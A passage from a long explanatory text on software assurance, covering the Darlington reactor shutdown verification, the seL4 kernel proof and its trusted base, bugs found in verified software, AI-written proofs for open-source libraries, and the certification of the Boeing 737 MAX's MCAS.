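Two buttons with two positions each make four combinations, and each row covers exactly one, so the table passes both checks. The English sentence fails both. If an operator presses both buttons, both halves of the sentence apply and contradict each other. If nobody presses either button, neither half applies. An engineer filling in the table has to decide these cases, which a programmer might otherwise settle without noticing. A more detailed version also allows for a stuck button, which gives each button three states and makes nine combinations. A new row, "either button stuck", covers five of them, and the original rows cover one each.

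Now take an invented piece of code for the same rule:

```
1   if OFF is pressed:   limit = cancelled
2   if ON is pressed:    limit = requested
```

An analyst derives its table by working through the four cases. If neither button is pressed, nothing changes. If one is pressed, only its line takes effect. If both are pressed, line 1 cancels the limit and line 2 immediately requests it again, so the result is "requested". The table records only the final value, so it omits the momentary "cancelled". All four rows match the requirement. If the programmer had written the two lines in the opposite order, the last row would read "cancelled" but the other three would still match, so a tester who pressed one button at a time would not find the error.

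The real routines were harder. One that Kelly shows, which averages neutron detector readings, has 34 executable lines, and he estimates its tables would fill about 21 pages. The teams did nearly all of this by hand, using Excel to lay out the tables. Parnas had written that inspectors need quiet time to think, with breaks and with evenings and weekends off, but Kelly remembers 60 to 70 hours of work a week for a year, with breaks spent on trips to the corner shop for snacks.

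Richard Taylor, who reviewed the material for the regulator, the AECB, took a month or two to master the notation. He then checked the proofs, often by writing his own, and questioned Ontario Hydro wherever his result differed. He told Craigen and colleagues that the tables made the system much easier to understand than the English had, and put every important decision in one large document. Rick Hohendorf, who led the work on the code tables at Ontario Hydro, said that nobody outside the development group had previously examined the code closely.

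### What the proof found and what the tests could show

The participants disagree about what this work uncovered. The engineer who led the writing of the requirements tables felt that the proofs did little except convince the AECB. According to Parnas, the review found a major error that earlier tests and reviews had missed, and its source was an ambiguity in the documents. His *Document Driven Testing and Inspection* (2005) refers to "serious errors" in Darlington programs that had undergone years of testing. Craigen and colleagues, who heard both sides, conclude that the teams found discrepancies and, in a few cases where safety was at issue, changed the code.

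The developers continued testing alongside the proof. They already tested single routines, combinations of routines and the complete system, and had to exercise every statement in the functional specification at least once. On Parnas's advice they added random tests on the installed computers. Because the program stores earlier readings, each test has to be a trajectory, a sequence of inputs over time, rather than a single set of readings. An example is a pressure that climbs for half a minute while one sensor flickers.

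A run of passed tests, like the Therac-25's 2,700 hours of use, can rule out only fairly frequent failures. Parnas gives the chance that a program failing on one demand in h will pass N random tests as (1 − 1/h)ᴺ. A program that fails once in 1,000 demands would pass 5,000 tests less than 1 percent of the time. It would take 5 million tests to catch a program that fails once in a million demands with the same certainty.

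These numbers are valid only if the test trajectories resemble real accidents, which Parnas considers the hardest requirement to meet. The trajectories must also be long enough to expose faults that develop slowly. Engineers can keep them shorter by resetting the program's memory at intervals, and Ontario Hydro did this to some extent. Parnas remained unhappy with the tests. On a visit to the station, he asked to see one set of results and found a discrepancy in it. The staff were processing the results by hand and were several months behind.

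### The licence and the bill

The inspection of the rod system began in August 1989, and in November the AECB allowed the first reactor to run at 1 percent of full power. In February 1990, after the inspection of the poison system, it allowed full power. By then everyone involved, Parnas included, thought the station should have its licence. In its letter, the AECB called the software acceptable for now but "unsuitable in the longer term", and told Ontario Hydro to redesign it once the two organizations had agreed on a standard.

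The order to redesign the shutdown software was meant to make it maintainable. Wassyng and colleagues explain that the first licence allowed no changes to the software. The design was so tangled that nobody could have judged the effect of a change without repeating the entire verification. The AECB's confidence applied only to the licensed version.

The utility had originally expected computers to save it 1 million dollars. Estimates of what it cost to verify them vary widely. Craigen and colleagues put the shutdown computers, including hardware, at about 16 million Canadian dollars, a quarter of it (4 million) for verification. They count 35 person-years for the walkthroughs. Kelly estimates more than 18 million dollars, apparently for 60 people working 60 hours a week for a year at 100 dollars an hour, and elsewhere says "upwards of" 30 million. The 4 million figure looks better supported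 as a cost of labour, since the managers remembered at most 25 to 30 people working on the verification at one time. The delay cost more than any of these estimates for verification. The station started at least two to three months late because of the shutdown software, and each month cost 20 million dollars in interest.

Accounts also differ on how much of this was avoidable. Parnas holds that a rewrite would have made the proof quicker. Ontario Hydro, AECL and Leveson disagreed that the code's old structure was to blame. Craigen and colleagues attribute most of the cost to proving everything by hand while learning a new technique. All these explanations are consistent with Wassyng and colleagues' conclusion that verification is much harder when it starts after the software is finished. The teams had to reconstruct requirements that nobody had written down precisely, and then work back to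 them from the code in one large step.

### The redesign and the audit of a slice

Ontario Hydro and AECL spent much of the 1990s on the new version. Their main principle was information hiding, which Parnas had urged in 1987. Engineers list likely future changes and confine each to a single module. For example, a sensor might turn a temperature of 500.3 kelvin into 3.4 volts, which the computer receives as the number 2,785. One module converts that number back to 500 kelvin, and the rest of the program does not depend on which sensor the station uses. If the station buys a new sensor, engineers change and verify that module.

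They also split the proof into two smaller steps, from requirements to design and from design to code. Lawford and Wassyng (2012), in *Formal Verification of Nuclear Systems*, report that the theorem prover PVS checked about 70 percent of more than 200 blocks of the design against the requirements. Engineers argued the rest by hand, mostly where timing mattered. They repeated by hand everything PVS had proved, because a fault in the tool could have let an error through. PVS was still useful because, after a change, it could rerun all its proofs overnight and list the ones that no longer held.

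Once the work was complete, the regulator chose one part of the system and had the developers explain the documents and proofs for that part, rather than examining everything as it had before. The developers could not predict which part it would choose, so they had to do all of the work properly. Wassyng and colleagues recommend this approach to other regulators, provided they have already satisfied themselves about the people and the process.

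That proviso is important. Suppose, for illustration, that a design has 200 blocks and the regulator examines 20. If careless work has left errors in ten blocks, the sample will include at least one of them about two times in three. If only one block has an error, the sample will miss it nine times in ten. An audit like this can therefore reveal careless work, but it is a poor way to find the last error in careful work. For that, the regulator has to rely on the developers' own proofs and tests.

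### Two verdicts from inside the project

Wassyng and colleagues conclude that the method has "stood the test of time", and the utility was still using a version of it decades later. Kelly concludes that the money bought "no increase in safety". Wassyng and Kelly both took part in the work they are judging. According to a biographical note from the US nuclear regulator, NRC's *Alan Wassyng*, he led one of the teams that turned the original code into tables, and he then helped to develop the new method. Kelly was one of the people who worked through that first year.

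Kelly and Wassyng and colleagues are partly judging different things. Kelly describes the verification of 1989 and 1990. Wassyng and colleagues also call that work extremely costly, but they mainly praise the method that grew out of it and complain that critics judge the whole approach by its painful start.

Kelly's claim about safety is too strong if the teams corrected even a few safety-related faults, as Craigen and colleagues report. Still, nobody has shown that any of those faults would have led to an accident. If the rod system had failed because of a fault, the poison system would still have been available to stop the reactor. The proof gave the regulator much more knowledge of the risk, which can be worth paying for even when the risk itself hardly changes. Without the proof, the AECB would have had to license the station on trust or keep it closed.

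Kelly's technical criticism is harder to answer. He says that the proof left out the kernel, the compiler, timing and the details of computer arithmetic, while the teams applied disproportionate rigour to the symbols. The kernel is the small program that manages the clock and errors in the poison system, and the compiler translates the programmer's text into machine instructions. Asmis confirms that the AECB checked the translation tools only by testing, because they had proved reliable in service. Timing did get some attention. Hohendorf says that the analysis exposed a few timing problems, and engineers separately examined processes that run side by side. But in the first volume of their survey, Craigen and colleagues list real-time behaviour, hardware and the environment in which programs run as "holes" in formal methods generally. At Darlington these gaps were part of the trusted base,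 which is everything assumed in a proof, and only tests on the actual computers covered them. Lawford and Wassyng themselves hold that a proof should not replace testing.

### Why the problem was small enough

Ontario Hydro could meet the AECB's demand because a shutdown system's task is simple. In the redesigned version, each trip computer in the rod system has 84 inputs and 27 outputs. Most of the calculations check that a weighted reading lies between two limits, and the output that matters is a single signal to stop the reactor or let it run. People interact with the running program only through a few buttons and calibration settings, so unlike the Therac-25, it does not depend on an operator interpreting a screen in time.

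Shutting the reactor down is also safe in every accident on the list, so the program can do it if a sensor fails or the readings make no sense. A needless shutdown is expensive, because other power stations have to make up the supply, but it does not endanger anyone. A designer can therefore safely make shutdown the response to most doubtful cases, which is impossible for a machine that can also do harm by stopping.

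The requirements came from physics that engineers understood well. Asmis describes how safety analysts start from an accident such as a broken pipe, calculate how pressure and temperature will rise, and derive the readings at which the reactor must stop. The tables could be precise because analysts had already worked out the right answer for each case. The proof did not test those calculations, so if the analysts had overlooked a type of accident, the code could have matched its tables and still failed to stop the reactor.

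The AECB did not ask for the same proof of the system that controls the reactor in normal operation. That system adjusts the power, raises alarms, keeps logs and runs other equipment, and Asmis considers such a proof too laborious for it. The station could run with unproved control software because the two shutdown systems, which were simple enough to verify, could stop the reactor if the control software failed.

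## The seL4 kernel: what a machine-checked proof covers

The engineers who verified the Darlington shutdown software relied on a compiler and a small kernel, neither of which they had proved correct. A kernel is the part of an operating system that has full control of the hardware. It shares out memory and processor time, carries messages between programs, and stops one program from reading or overwriting another's data. If an infusion pump runs its motor control and network software on one processor, an error in the kernel could let a fault in the network software change the motor's speed, even when the motor control software has been proved correct.

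In 2009 a team at NICTA, an Australian research centre, proved that the roughly 8,700 lines of C in a kernel called seL4 refine an abstract specification (Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues, 2009, *seL4*). seL4 is a microkernel, so it has only the basic functions and leaves device drivers and file systems to ordinary programs. People wrote the proof and a computer checked every step, whereas at Darlington people had also done nearly all the checking.

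### Refinement in a small example

A program refines a specification if everything the program can do is something the specification allows. Take an invented kernel that hands out pages, which are blocks of memory of a fixed size. The specification treats the free pages as a set F:

```
allocate:   if F is not empty, choose some page p in F,
            remove p from F and return p
```

The C code has no sets. It keeps page numbers in an array called list, with n as the count of free pages:

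```
allocate:   n = n - 1;
            return list[n];
```

To compare the two, the proof needs the rule that F is the set of the first n entries of the list. It also needs three conditions.

- The precondition must hold before the function runs. Here it is n > 0, because with n = 0 the code would read memory in front of the array.
- The postcondition must hold afterwards: the page returned was free before the call and is not free now.
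- The invariant must hold before and after every operation: no page appears in the list twice.

If the list is 4, 7, 9, the code returns 9 and leaves 4 and 7, which is F with 9 removed. The same reasoning works for any list that satisfies the invariant, because the remaining entries all differ from the one returned. It fails for a list that breaks the invariant, such as 7, 4, 7, where the code returns 7 but page 7 still counts as free. Two calls later, the code gives the same page to a second program, which can then read the first program's data. So the proof also has to show that every other operation preserves the invariant, including the one that takes pages back.

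If each step of the code matches a step that the specification allows, then every sequence of steps in the code matches a sequence that the specification allows. Engineers can then prove that no page ever has two owners by reasoning only about the specification, which is much shorter than the code, and the result also holds for the code.

The specification lets the code choose any free page, and the code always takes the last one. That freedom is harmless, but the specification also leaves open what the page contains. If the previous owner's password is still on the page, the next program gets the password, and the code still refines its specification.

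### Twenty person-years and 160 defects

The seL4 team built the proof in two steps, one from the abstract specification to a detailed design and one from that design to the C code. It has 200,000 lines, or 23 for every line of C, and took 20 person-years, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). Klein and colleagues attribute about 11 of those person-years to seL4 itself and the rest to tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Designing and writing the kernel had taken about 2.2 person-years.

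Tests and early use had exposed 16 defects in the C code, and the proof exposed another 144. The comparison somewhat understates what testing can find, since nobody had yet tested seL4 as thoroughly as a commercial product. None of the 144 was an algorithmic flaw, because the first step of the proof had already dealt with those. That step led to about 500 changes in the specification and the design, around half of which concerned errors.

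The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional defect in the verified code in more than 15 years of testing and deployment since 2009. The project is describing its own product, but it also reports that users and testers have found defects in versions of the kernel that the proof does not cover, such as the multicore version. Even in verified versions, they have found small defects in every kind of code that the proof assumes is correct.

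### The trusted base

Klein and colleagues stated in 2009 what they had assumed. Later proofs removed one item from the list, for some versions of the kernel:

| Assumed correct in 2009 | Position since |
|---|---|
| The C compiler | No longer assumed in versions with a proof about the machine code |
| Hand-written assembly code | Still assumed |
| The code that starts the kernel | Still assumed |
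| Management of the processor's caches | Still assumed, and tested |
| The hardware | Still assumed |

The machine-code proof shows that the instructions the processor runs do what the C code describes, so a compiler error could no longer go undetected. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, describes another proof that doesn't require trusting a compiler, this one about a complete Linux program in the machine code of ordinary PCs.

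The seL4 team also proved that the specification enforces isolation, so a program without permission cannot change another's data, block its access to resources or learn its information. These theorems depend on a correct set-up. If an engineer gives two programs write access to each other's memory, the kernel will let them change each other's data.

The proof checker is also part of the trusted base. seL4 uses Isabelle/HOL, which was designed so that only a small part of it has to be correct. Lean, a newer proof checker, has had bugs, but Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written its core several times in different languages, and an error in one version is unlikely to recur in another. Bigger checkers are less reassuring. The Linux kernel uses the eBPF verifier to decide whether small programs may run inside it.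 Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that Anthropic's researchers used AI to find more than 100 bugs in the verifier in 2026.

### A leak that the model left out

In January 2018 researchers published two attacks, Spectre and Meltdown, that exploit how processors save time. A processor that is waiting for slow memory guesses which instructions will come next and runs them early. If the guess was wrong it throws the results away, but any data it fetched stay in the cache, a small and fast memory. An attacker can use this in three steps:

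1. The attacker provokes a wrong guess that makes the processor read a secret byte, say 83, and then fetch entry 83 of a table.
2. The processor notices the mistake and discards both values.
3. The attacker times a read of each of the table's 256 entries. Entry 83 arrives sooner than the others because it is in the cache, so the secret was 83.

Meltdown used the same timing trick to read the kernel's own memory from an ordinary program.

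Böhme (2024), in *Guarantees in Software Security*, notes that the seL4 team proved its theorem about information flow five years before Spectre, and he writes that Spectre violates the verified property. That claim is slightly too strong, because by his own description the theorem concerns flows through storage, meaning places where one program writes a value and another can read it. The attacker in the example infers the secret from a delay instead of reading it from such a place. The theorem is still true of the model, which does not describe how long a memory read takes, but a customer who took it to mean "no program can learn another's secrets" was wrong. The infusion pump's air alarm had a similar gap, since the proved property concerned the sensor's reading and not the air.

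Reading the 2009 assumptions more carefully would not have closed this gap. They included "the hardware is correct", and by the usual standard it was, because it computed the right answers. According to Böhme, no one before 2017 had anticipated how this early guessing, known as speculative execution, would affect security.

### Where verified software has gone wrong

seL4 is one project with an unusually careful team. Compilers provide a broader test, because one of them has a proof and its competitors do not. CompCert translates C into machine code, and its developers proved that the translation preserves a program's behaviour. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts it among the first major successes in verifying large software.

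*Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) presents Csmith, a tool the team wrote to generate random C programs. They compiled each program with several compilers, ran the compiled versions and compared the outputs. If two outputs differed, at least one compiler had produced wrong code. The team reported more than 325 bugs to compiler developers. In about six years of processor time spent testing CompCert, they found errors only outside the proved part.

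Böhme recounts, however, that Kang and colleagues later found two bugs in the proved part. One could affect programs built from several source files, a case that the specification had missed. Csmith could not have exposed this bug, because it writes each test program as a single file. The other bug followed from a false axiom, a statement that the proof assumes.

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for such gaps in three verified distributed systems, in which several computers must agree on shared data. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* lists 16 bugs, some of which crashed servers or returned wrong results. The bugs were most often where verified code met unverified code, for instance when it read from a disk or a network. Others were in the specifications and the verification tools. None were in the protocols that the proofs covered.

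Both this study and the compiler study found that errors survive outside the proof. Their results look opposite because the systems differ in how much the proof leaves out. A compiler reads a file and writes a file, while a distributed system depends on networks, disks and other machines that fail in awkward ways. Attackers will concentrate on the parts outside the proof. Böhme cites two processor designs whose developers had published security proofs. Bognar and colleagues attacked both and found nine false assumptions and seven attacker capabilities that the proofs had not modelled.

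The pattern has continued in 2026. AI agents wrote and formally verified a data-compression program called lean-zip, and a tester then used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to attack it. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) reports 105 million runs with no memory errors in the application's own code. The tester found two bugs, one in a part of the program that had no specification and the other in the Lean runtime, the supporting code that every Lean program needs.

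Developers and critics can disagree about what such bugs show. In February 2026, Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs' Verified Code* described five vulnerabilities in a group of partly verified cryptographic libraries. The developers replied in Cryspen's *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that no one had yet found a bug in the verified code. The dispute is largely about where the verified code ends. Users seldom know which of a library's functions have a proof, so calling the library "verified" can mislead them even if the developers are right.

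### Claude's proofs for 123 libraries

Until recently, that boundary mattered to few projects because few could afford a proof. Kleppmann (2025) argued in *Prediction* that AI would change this. Language models make things up, but this hardly matters in a proof because the checker rejects any invalid step and the model tries again.

Ten months later, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) announced that Claude had written proofs for 123 open-source libraries in a project with the verification company Theorem. The project started from fuzzing, in which a tool feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs and waits for a crash. Google's OSS-Fuzz project maintains small test programs for fuzzing that each pass an input to some part of a library. Claude's proofs cover all inputs up to a limit, whereas fuzzing shows only that none of the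 inputs tried so far has caused a crash.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that each theorem covers one test program, compiled for RISC-V processors and running as a single thread with a fixed amount of memory on a model of Linux. The memory limit was 64 MB. Within those bounds, the program exits normally, without a crash, memory error or failed assertion (an assertion is a check that the programmer wrote into the code). The Rocq proof checker accepted the proofs.

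| | seL4, 2009 | Open-source libraries, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Covered | One kernel | 239 test programs for 123 libraries |
| Property | The code does only what its specification allows | The program exits normally |
| Length of proof | 200,000 lines | About 180 million lines |
| Time | 20 person-years | A few weeks |

The 2026 proof lengths come from RBC-Ukraine's *Приховані помилки у ПЗ*, which puts a typical proof at 600,000 lines, three times the length of seL4's entire proof. The times are not directly comparable, since a few calendar weeks might include a great deal of computing and some expert labour. Even so, the drop from decades of work to weeks is too large to be explained by differences in how the time was counted.

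The proofs also exposed bugs that years of fuzzing had missed. Triggering one of them, in an image decoder, takes an input of almost 64 MB and more than 2 GB of memory. Claude patched the bugs it found and proved the patched code, so for those libraries the guarantee does not cover the version people had already installed. Claude could not prove some targets at all, and Anthropic is publishing their specifications so that others can try.

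Other developers also report that verification now takes less human effort. In *finding bugs that frontier models miss*, Category Labs expects that a proof about its blockchain that took four person-weeks in 2025 would now be mostly automatic. The developers of Lean (2026) quote an engineer on SymCrypt, Microsoft's cryptographic library, who says the team now verifies code faster than it writes it.

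### Who decides what to prove

The library proofs needed no new specifications because almost everyone wants a program to exit normally. A decompression library that always returned the wrong file would meet that requirement, unless the test program contained an assertion that compared the contents. Ruling out wrong files requires a specification of the correct output.

Sometimes an existing program defines correct behavior. Theorem's *lf-lean* describes a project to translate code from Rocq to Lean, in which a tool derived 1,276 specifications from the original source. Each requires the translation to mean the same as the original. This works well for translating or speeding up old software, which makes up much of programming. But if the original contains a mistake, the translation must reproduce it to meet the specification.

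For new code, the intention has to come from a person or from a guess at what the person wanted. Anthropic's bug-finding experiment suggests how much harder guessing is. The researchers took 21 known bugs in which software broke one of its own rules, such as how a database should sort. They had the model Claude Mythos 5 attempt an informal proof that the code was correct and look for the place where the proof failed. Help Net Security reports that the model found all 21 bugs when it was given the rule, but only eight when it had to infer the rule from the code.

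Models are getting better at the inference. In a test that used a different method, code review by an AI agent, and again withheld the rules, Claude Opus 4.5 found five of the bugs and the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 found 15. Part of that gain may come from memory, since recent models could recall many of the older bugs without seeing any code. Of the nine bugs that no model recalled, Opus 4.5 found one and Mythos 5.2 found five. This is progress on an easier problem than the general one, because finished code contains many clues to its purpose and a request for new software may contain very few.

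It might seem that a second AI model could write the specification and so catch the first one's misunderstandings. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses a formula from research on software reliability to show what that depends on. Let b be the chance that one model misreads a requirement when it writes the code, and t the chance that the other misreads it in the same way when it writes the specification. Both chances vary from one requirement to the next:

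```
chance that both misread it = average b × average t + covariance of b and t
```

The covariance is positive if the same requirements are hard for both models. Suppose that each model misreads one requirement in ten. If their mistakes are unrelated, both misread one in 100. Now suppose that a fifth of the requirements are ambiguous, and that each model independently misreads half of those and no others. Each still misreads one in ten, but both misread one in 20. When both misread a requirement, the code matches the specification and the checker accepts the proof, but the program does the wrong thing.

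Nobody has measured this covariance for specifications in practice. Ghanem hypothesizes more generally that AI systems of similar origin fail together when they build and check software, but he cites two 2026 studies in which coding agents that worked separately often failed on the same inputs, as the separate human teams discussed at Darlington tended to do.

Ghanem concludes that people should keep authority over the specification. They then have to read it, which is slow. Dalal, in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude*, found that most of the human labour in one AI-written proof went into the definitions and theorem statements, which people still had to check by hand against the original paper. According to Böhme, Benjamin Pierce, a leading researcher in the field, needed a week with the seL4 proof before he could give two lectures on it, and a hospital buying a pump has nobody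 with his expertise on its staff.

Tests and further proofs can make a specification easier to review. The seL4 developers test whether the kernel behaves as they intended, not just as they specified. They also prove isolation theorems, which check the long specification against a few short statements about what one program may do to another. Many more projects could use such theorems if proofs took little effort. An engineer could ask an AI model to prove, from the page allocator's specification, that no program ever receives another's data. The attempt would fail, and the failure would point to the password left on the page. But the engineer would first have to think of asking about leftover data. Metz, in *Cyber Defence*, doubts that designers can anticipate everything that will go wrong in software whose users and surroundings are less predictable than a kernel's.

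## Airliner certification and the Boeing 737 MAX

An airliner is harder to specify than a kernel or a reactor shutdown system. Its many computers affect one another, it flies through all kinds of weather, and its designers rely on two pilots to handle some failures. Nobody has proved a whole aircraft correct. Regulators instead demand more evidence where a failure could do more harm. Airliners approved this way have a very good safety record, but the Boeing 737 MAX was also approved this way, and two of them crashed within five months, killing 346 people.

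### How severity decides the evidence

Certification starts with a functional hazard assessment. Engineers list what the aircraft and its systems should do, ask how each function could go wrong, and assign each failure a severity class. The class limits how often the failure may happen. Under the software standard DO-178C, the class normally also determines how thoroughly engineers must check any program that could cause the failure.

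| Class | Typical effect | Limit per flight hour | Software level | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 10⁻³ | D | No set share of the code |
| Major | Less control or redundancy, or noticeably more work | 10⁻⁵ | C | Every statement |
| Hazardous | Much smaller safety margins, perhaps a few deaths | 10⁻⁷ | B | Also both outcomes of every decision |
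| Catastrophic | The crew cannot continue safe flight and land | 10⁻⁹ | A | Also the separate effect of every condition |

The limit of one in a billion comes from the idea that a catastrophic failure should never happen in the whole life of an aircraft type. *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) puts that life at 100 million to a billion flights of about 90 minutes each. European guidance reaches the same figure from accident records. Older aircraft had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and system failures caused about a tenth of these, or one per ten million hours. The guidance simply assumes that an aircraft has 100 possible catastrophic failures, so each is allowed a hundredth of that rate, or one in a billion hours. A second rule is that no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however improbable that failure is.

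DO-178C also requires engineers to trace every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and to trace the code back to the requirements so that they can find any code without one. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* reports that regulators are still working out how to apply such principles to machine learning.

Structural coverage measures how much of the code the tests have exercised. Take a simplified rule for MCAS, the flight-control function involved in both MAX crashes:

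```
if autopilot off AND flaps up AND angle reading > limit:
    push the nose down
```

One test with all three conditions true exercises every statement. Level B needs a second test, in which the program does not push the nose down. Level A requires evidence that each condition can change the result by itself, which takes four tests:

| Autopilot off | Flaps up | Angle reading > limit | Push the nose down? |
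|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Yes | Yes | No | No |

Suppose the program reads the flap position from the wrong place in memory, where the value is always "up". The first and last tests, which are enough to satisfy level B, would still pass, and only the third would expose the error. But none of the four tests checks whether the angle reading is correct, so they would also pass if the sensor were broken.

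Engineers assign probabilities to hardware failures in their fault trees, but they rely on rigorous development to keep out programming errors, so a software level is not a failure rate.

### Why nobody can test for one in a billion

Suppose a system fails at random at a constant rate of r per hour. The chance that it runs for n hours without a failure is e^(−rn). The 95 percent upper bound is the rate at which such a run would have only a 5 percent chance:

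```
e^(−rn) = 0.05
     rn = ln 20, or about 3
      r = about 3/n
```

The earlier bound for the Therac-25 follows from the same rule. To show a failure rate below 10⁻⁹ per hour, engineers would need three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. A thousand copies running continuously would take 340 years, and any change to the software could mean restarting the test.

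Bloomfield and Rushby use a different rule, which estimates the chance of future operation without failure instead of bounding the failure rate. If analysts start with no information and treat all failure rates as equally likely, then after n hours without a failure, the chance of another m hours without one is n/(n + m). A billion hours of testing without a failure would therefore give only even odds of another billion without one.

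Two papers in 1993 examined whether other evidence could replace the missing hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA rejected two common shortcuts. The first is to extrapolate from the rate at which faults appear while programmers repair them, but for very low failure rates this also takes impossibly long tests. The second is to run programs written by separate teams and assume that they fail independently, but nobody can confirm that assumption in a reasonable time either. Suppose each of two programs fails once in 100,000 hours. For the pair to reach a failure rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, fewer than one in 10,000 of each program's failures can be shared. By the rule of three, confirming this would take 30,000 failures without a shared one, which at 100,000 hours per failure is three billion hours again.

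Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini of City University in London also considered good development practice, the record of earlier products, and formal proof. They thought these could all raise confidence, but not enough to justify a figure near 10⁻⁹. Earlier products have not run for long enough, and nobody knows exactly how much a better process lowers the failure rate. They accepted that a system might be that reliable, but held that nobody could establish this before the system went into service.

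### What design and service history add

Defenders of certification reply that, besides testing, aviation engineers study the design, add redundant parts, and learn from aircraft already in service. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how this evidence might combine.

Suppose that reviewers who have examined a design are 95 percent confident that it has no dangerous fault. If it does have one, it fails at some unknown rate r. The chance that it passes n hours of tests and then fails within the next 10n hours is:

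```
0.05 × (e^(−rn) − e^(−11rn))
```

At the worst possible value of r, this is just under 4 percent. Analysts who started with no information would estimate a 91 percent chance of failure, so the reviewers' confidence greatly lowers the estimate. Bloomfield and Rushby then propose to proceed year by year. If the first few aircraft will fly 100,000 hours in their first year, 10,000 hours of tests are enough to begin, and each year without a failure supports a forecast for a larger fleet. They accept that the earliest passengers run a greater risk.

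The 95 percent figure is the weak point of this argument because it is a judgement about the design that no test of practical length can confirm. If it is right, the chance that a fault ever causes a failure is at most 5 percent before any testing. In the worst case, the 10,000 hours of testing only reduce the first year's risk to about 4 percent, so nearly all the assurance comes from that judgement.

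Airline safety records give that judgement some support. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) cites a worldwide average of one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over five years. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, convened the international panel that wrote it. At 90 minutes a flight, the average is roughly one crash per 4 million hours from all causes, including bad weather and human error. Methods that often missed dangerous faults would be very unlikely to produce such a record. But crashes from all causes are still about 250 times as frequent as one in a billion hours, so the record cannot confirm that any particular function meets that figure.

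In 2007, before the MAX, the National Research Council wrote that software had seldom been blamed directly for an air disaster but had contributed to some accidents and near misses. In August 2005, the instruments of a Boeing 777 leaving Perth, Australia, warned both that it was flying too fast and that it was almost too slow to stay in the air. A motion sensor had failed, and after a restart the software did not check whether the sensor was still faulty. In several other accidents, the software worked as designed but not as the pilots expected.

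### MCAS and the word "major"

The 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and Boeing found that they tended to push the nose up at a high angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air). Boeing therefore added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When a sensor showed a high angle of attack, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabilizer, a large movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two such sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time. According to the *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's accident investigators, MCAS also kept the handling so close to that of the previous model that pilots needed no simulator training.

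In 2012, when MCAS could move the stabilizer by at most 0.6 degrees, Boeing's engineers assessed what would happen if it acted when it should not. They classed the failure in normal flight as "major". According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process and the Effects of Multiple* (2019), they assumed that pilots would readily notice the movement and could counter it with the ordinary controls and without exceptional skill. They also assumed that pilots would immediately trim the aircraft, which means resetting the stabilizer so that they no longer have to pull on the control column, and would follow a memorised procedure if necessary.

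FAA guidance for test flights often allowed one second to notice a fault and three to react. MCAS moved the stabilizer 0.27 degrees per second, or about 1.1 degrees in four seconds, which Boeing expected pilots to handle easily. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no study that supported these times. In a NASA experiment, airline pilots took much longer, even when they expected the event.

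The classification determined how closely Boeing had to examine the design. Suppose a sensor gives a falsely high reading once in a million hours. A design that depends on that sensor alone meets the limit for a major failure, 10⁻⁵ per hour, but exceeds the limit for a hazardous failure, 10⁻⁷ per hour, by a factor of ten. If the failure is catastrophic, the design breaks the rule against single failures, however reliable the sensor is. KNKT notes that Boeing had to carry out an FMEA and a fault tree analysis only for hazardous and catastrophic failures. An FMEA could have shown that a single faulty sensor was enough to activate MCAS.

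Boeing classed the failure as hazardous during unusual manoeuvres outside normal flight. It met the limit for hazardous failures by factoring in a 1-in-1,000 chance that an aircraft would be in such a manoeuvre, which allowed the system's own failure rate to be as high as 10⁻⁴. The Joint Authorities Technical Review objected that this was not a standard way to show compliance.

In the simulator, Boeing's engineers moved the stabilizer directly, without simulating a faulty sensor, and watched how pilots responded. On the MAX, a sensor that reads too high also sets off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn that the wing is about to lose lift, and triggers alerts that the two sides of the cockpit show different speeds and altitudes. The pilots in the simulator only had to recognise the stabilizer movement, without these distractions.

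In March 2016, after flight tests, Boeing raised the maximum stabilizer movement at low speed to 2.5 degrees. A full MCAS command now lasted about nine seconds instead of two. KNKT gives two accounts of how the hazard was reassessed. In one, pilots tried the full 2.5 degrees in the simulator and rated the failure as minor. In the other, nobody simulated more than the original 0.6 degrees. In either case, Boeing kept the hazard classification at "major".

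The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had last updated the safety assessment for an earlier version of the MCAS requirements, which included only the high-speed values. If the angle-of-attack reading stayed high after a pilot had trimmed the aircraft, MCAS would start again five seconds later. Boeing reasoned that several false activations were no worse than one, since the pilot would correct each of them. A separate analysis of combined failures considered only the worst case for the sensors, in which one failed and the other gave a false reading. This case was already catastrophic before Boeing added MCAS, so the engineers saw no need to revise the analysis, and so they missed that a single false reading, which was much more likely, had become far more dangerous.

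### Three crews

In October 2018 a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, replaced the left sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX. The new one read about 21 degrees too high. On the next flight, which lasted about 96 minutes, the stick shaker stayed on from take-off to landing. After MCAS had pushed the nose down three times, the captain switched off the stabilizer's electric motor, and the crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight. He reported the speed and altitude alerts, but not the stick shaker or that he had switched off the motor.

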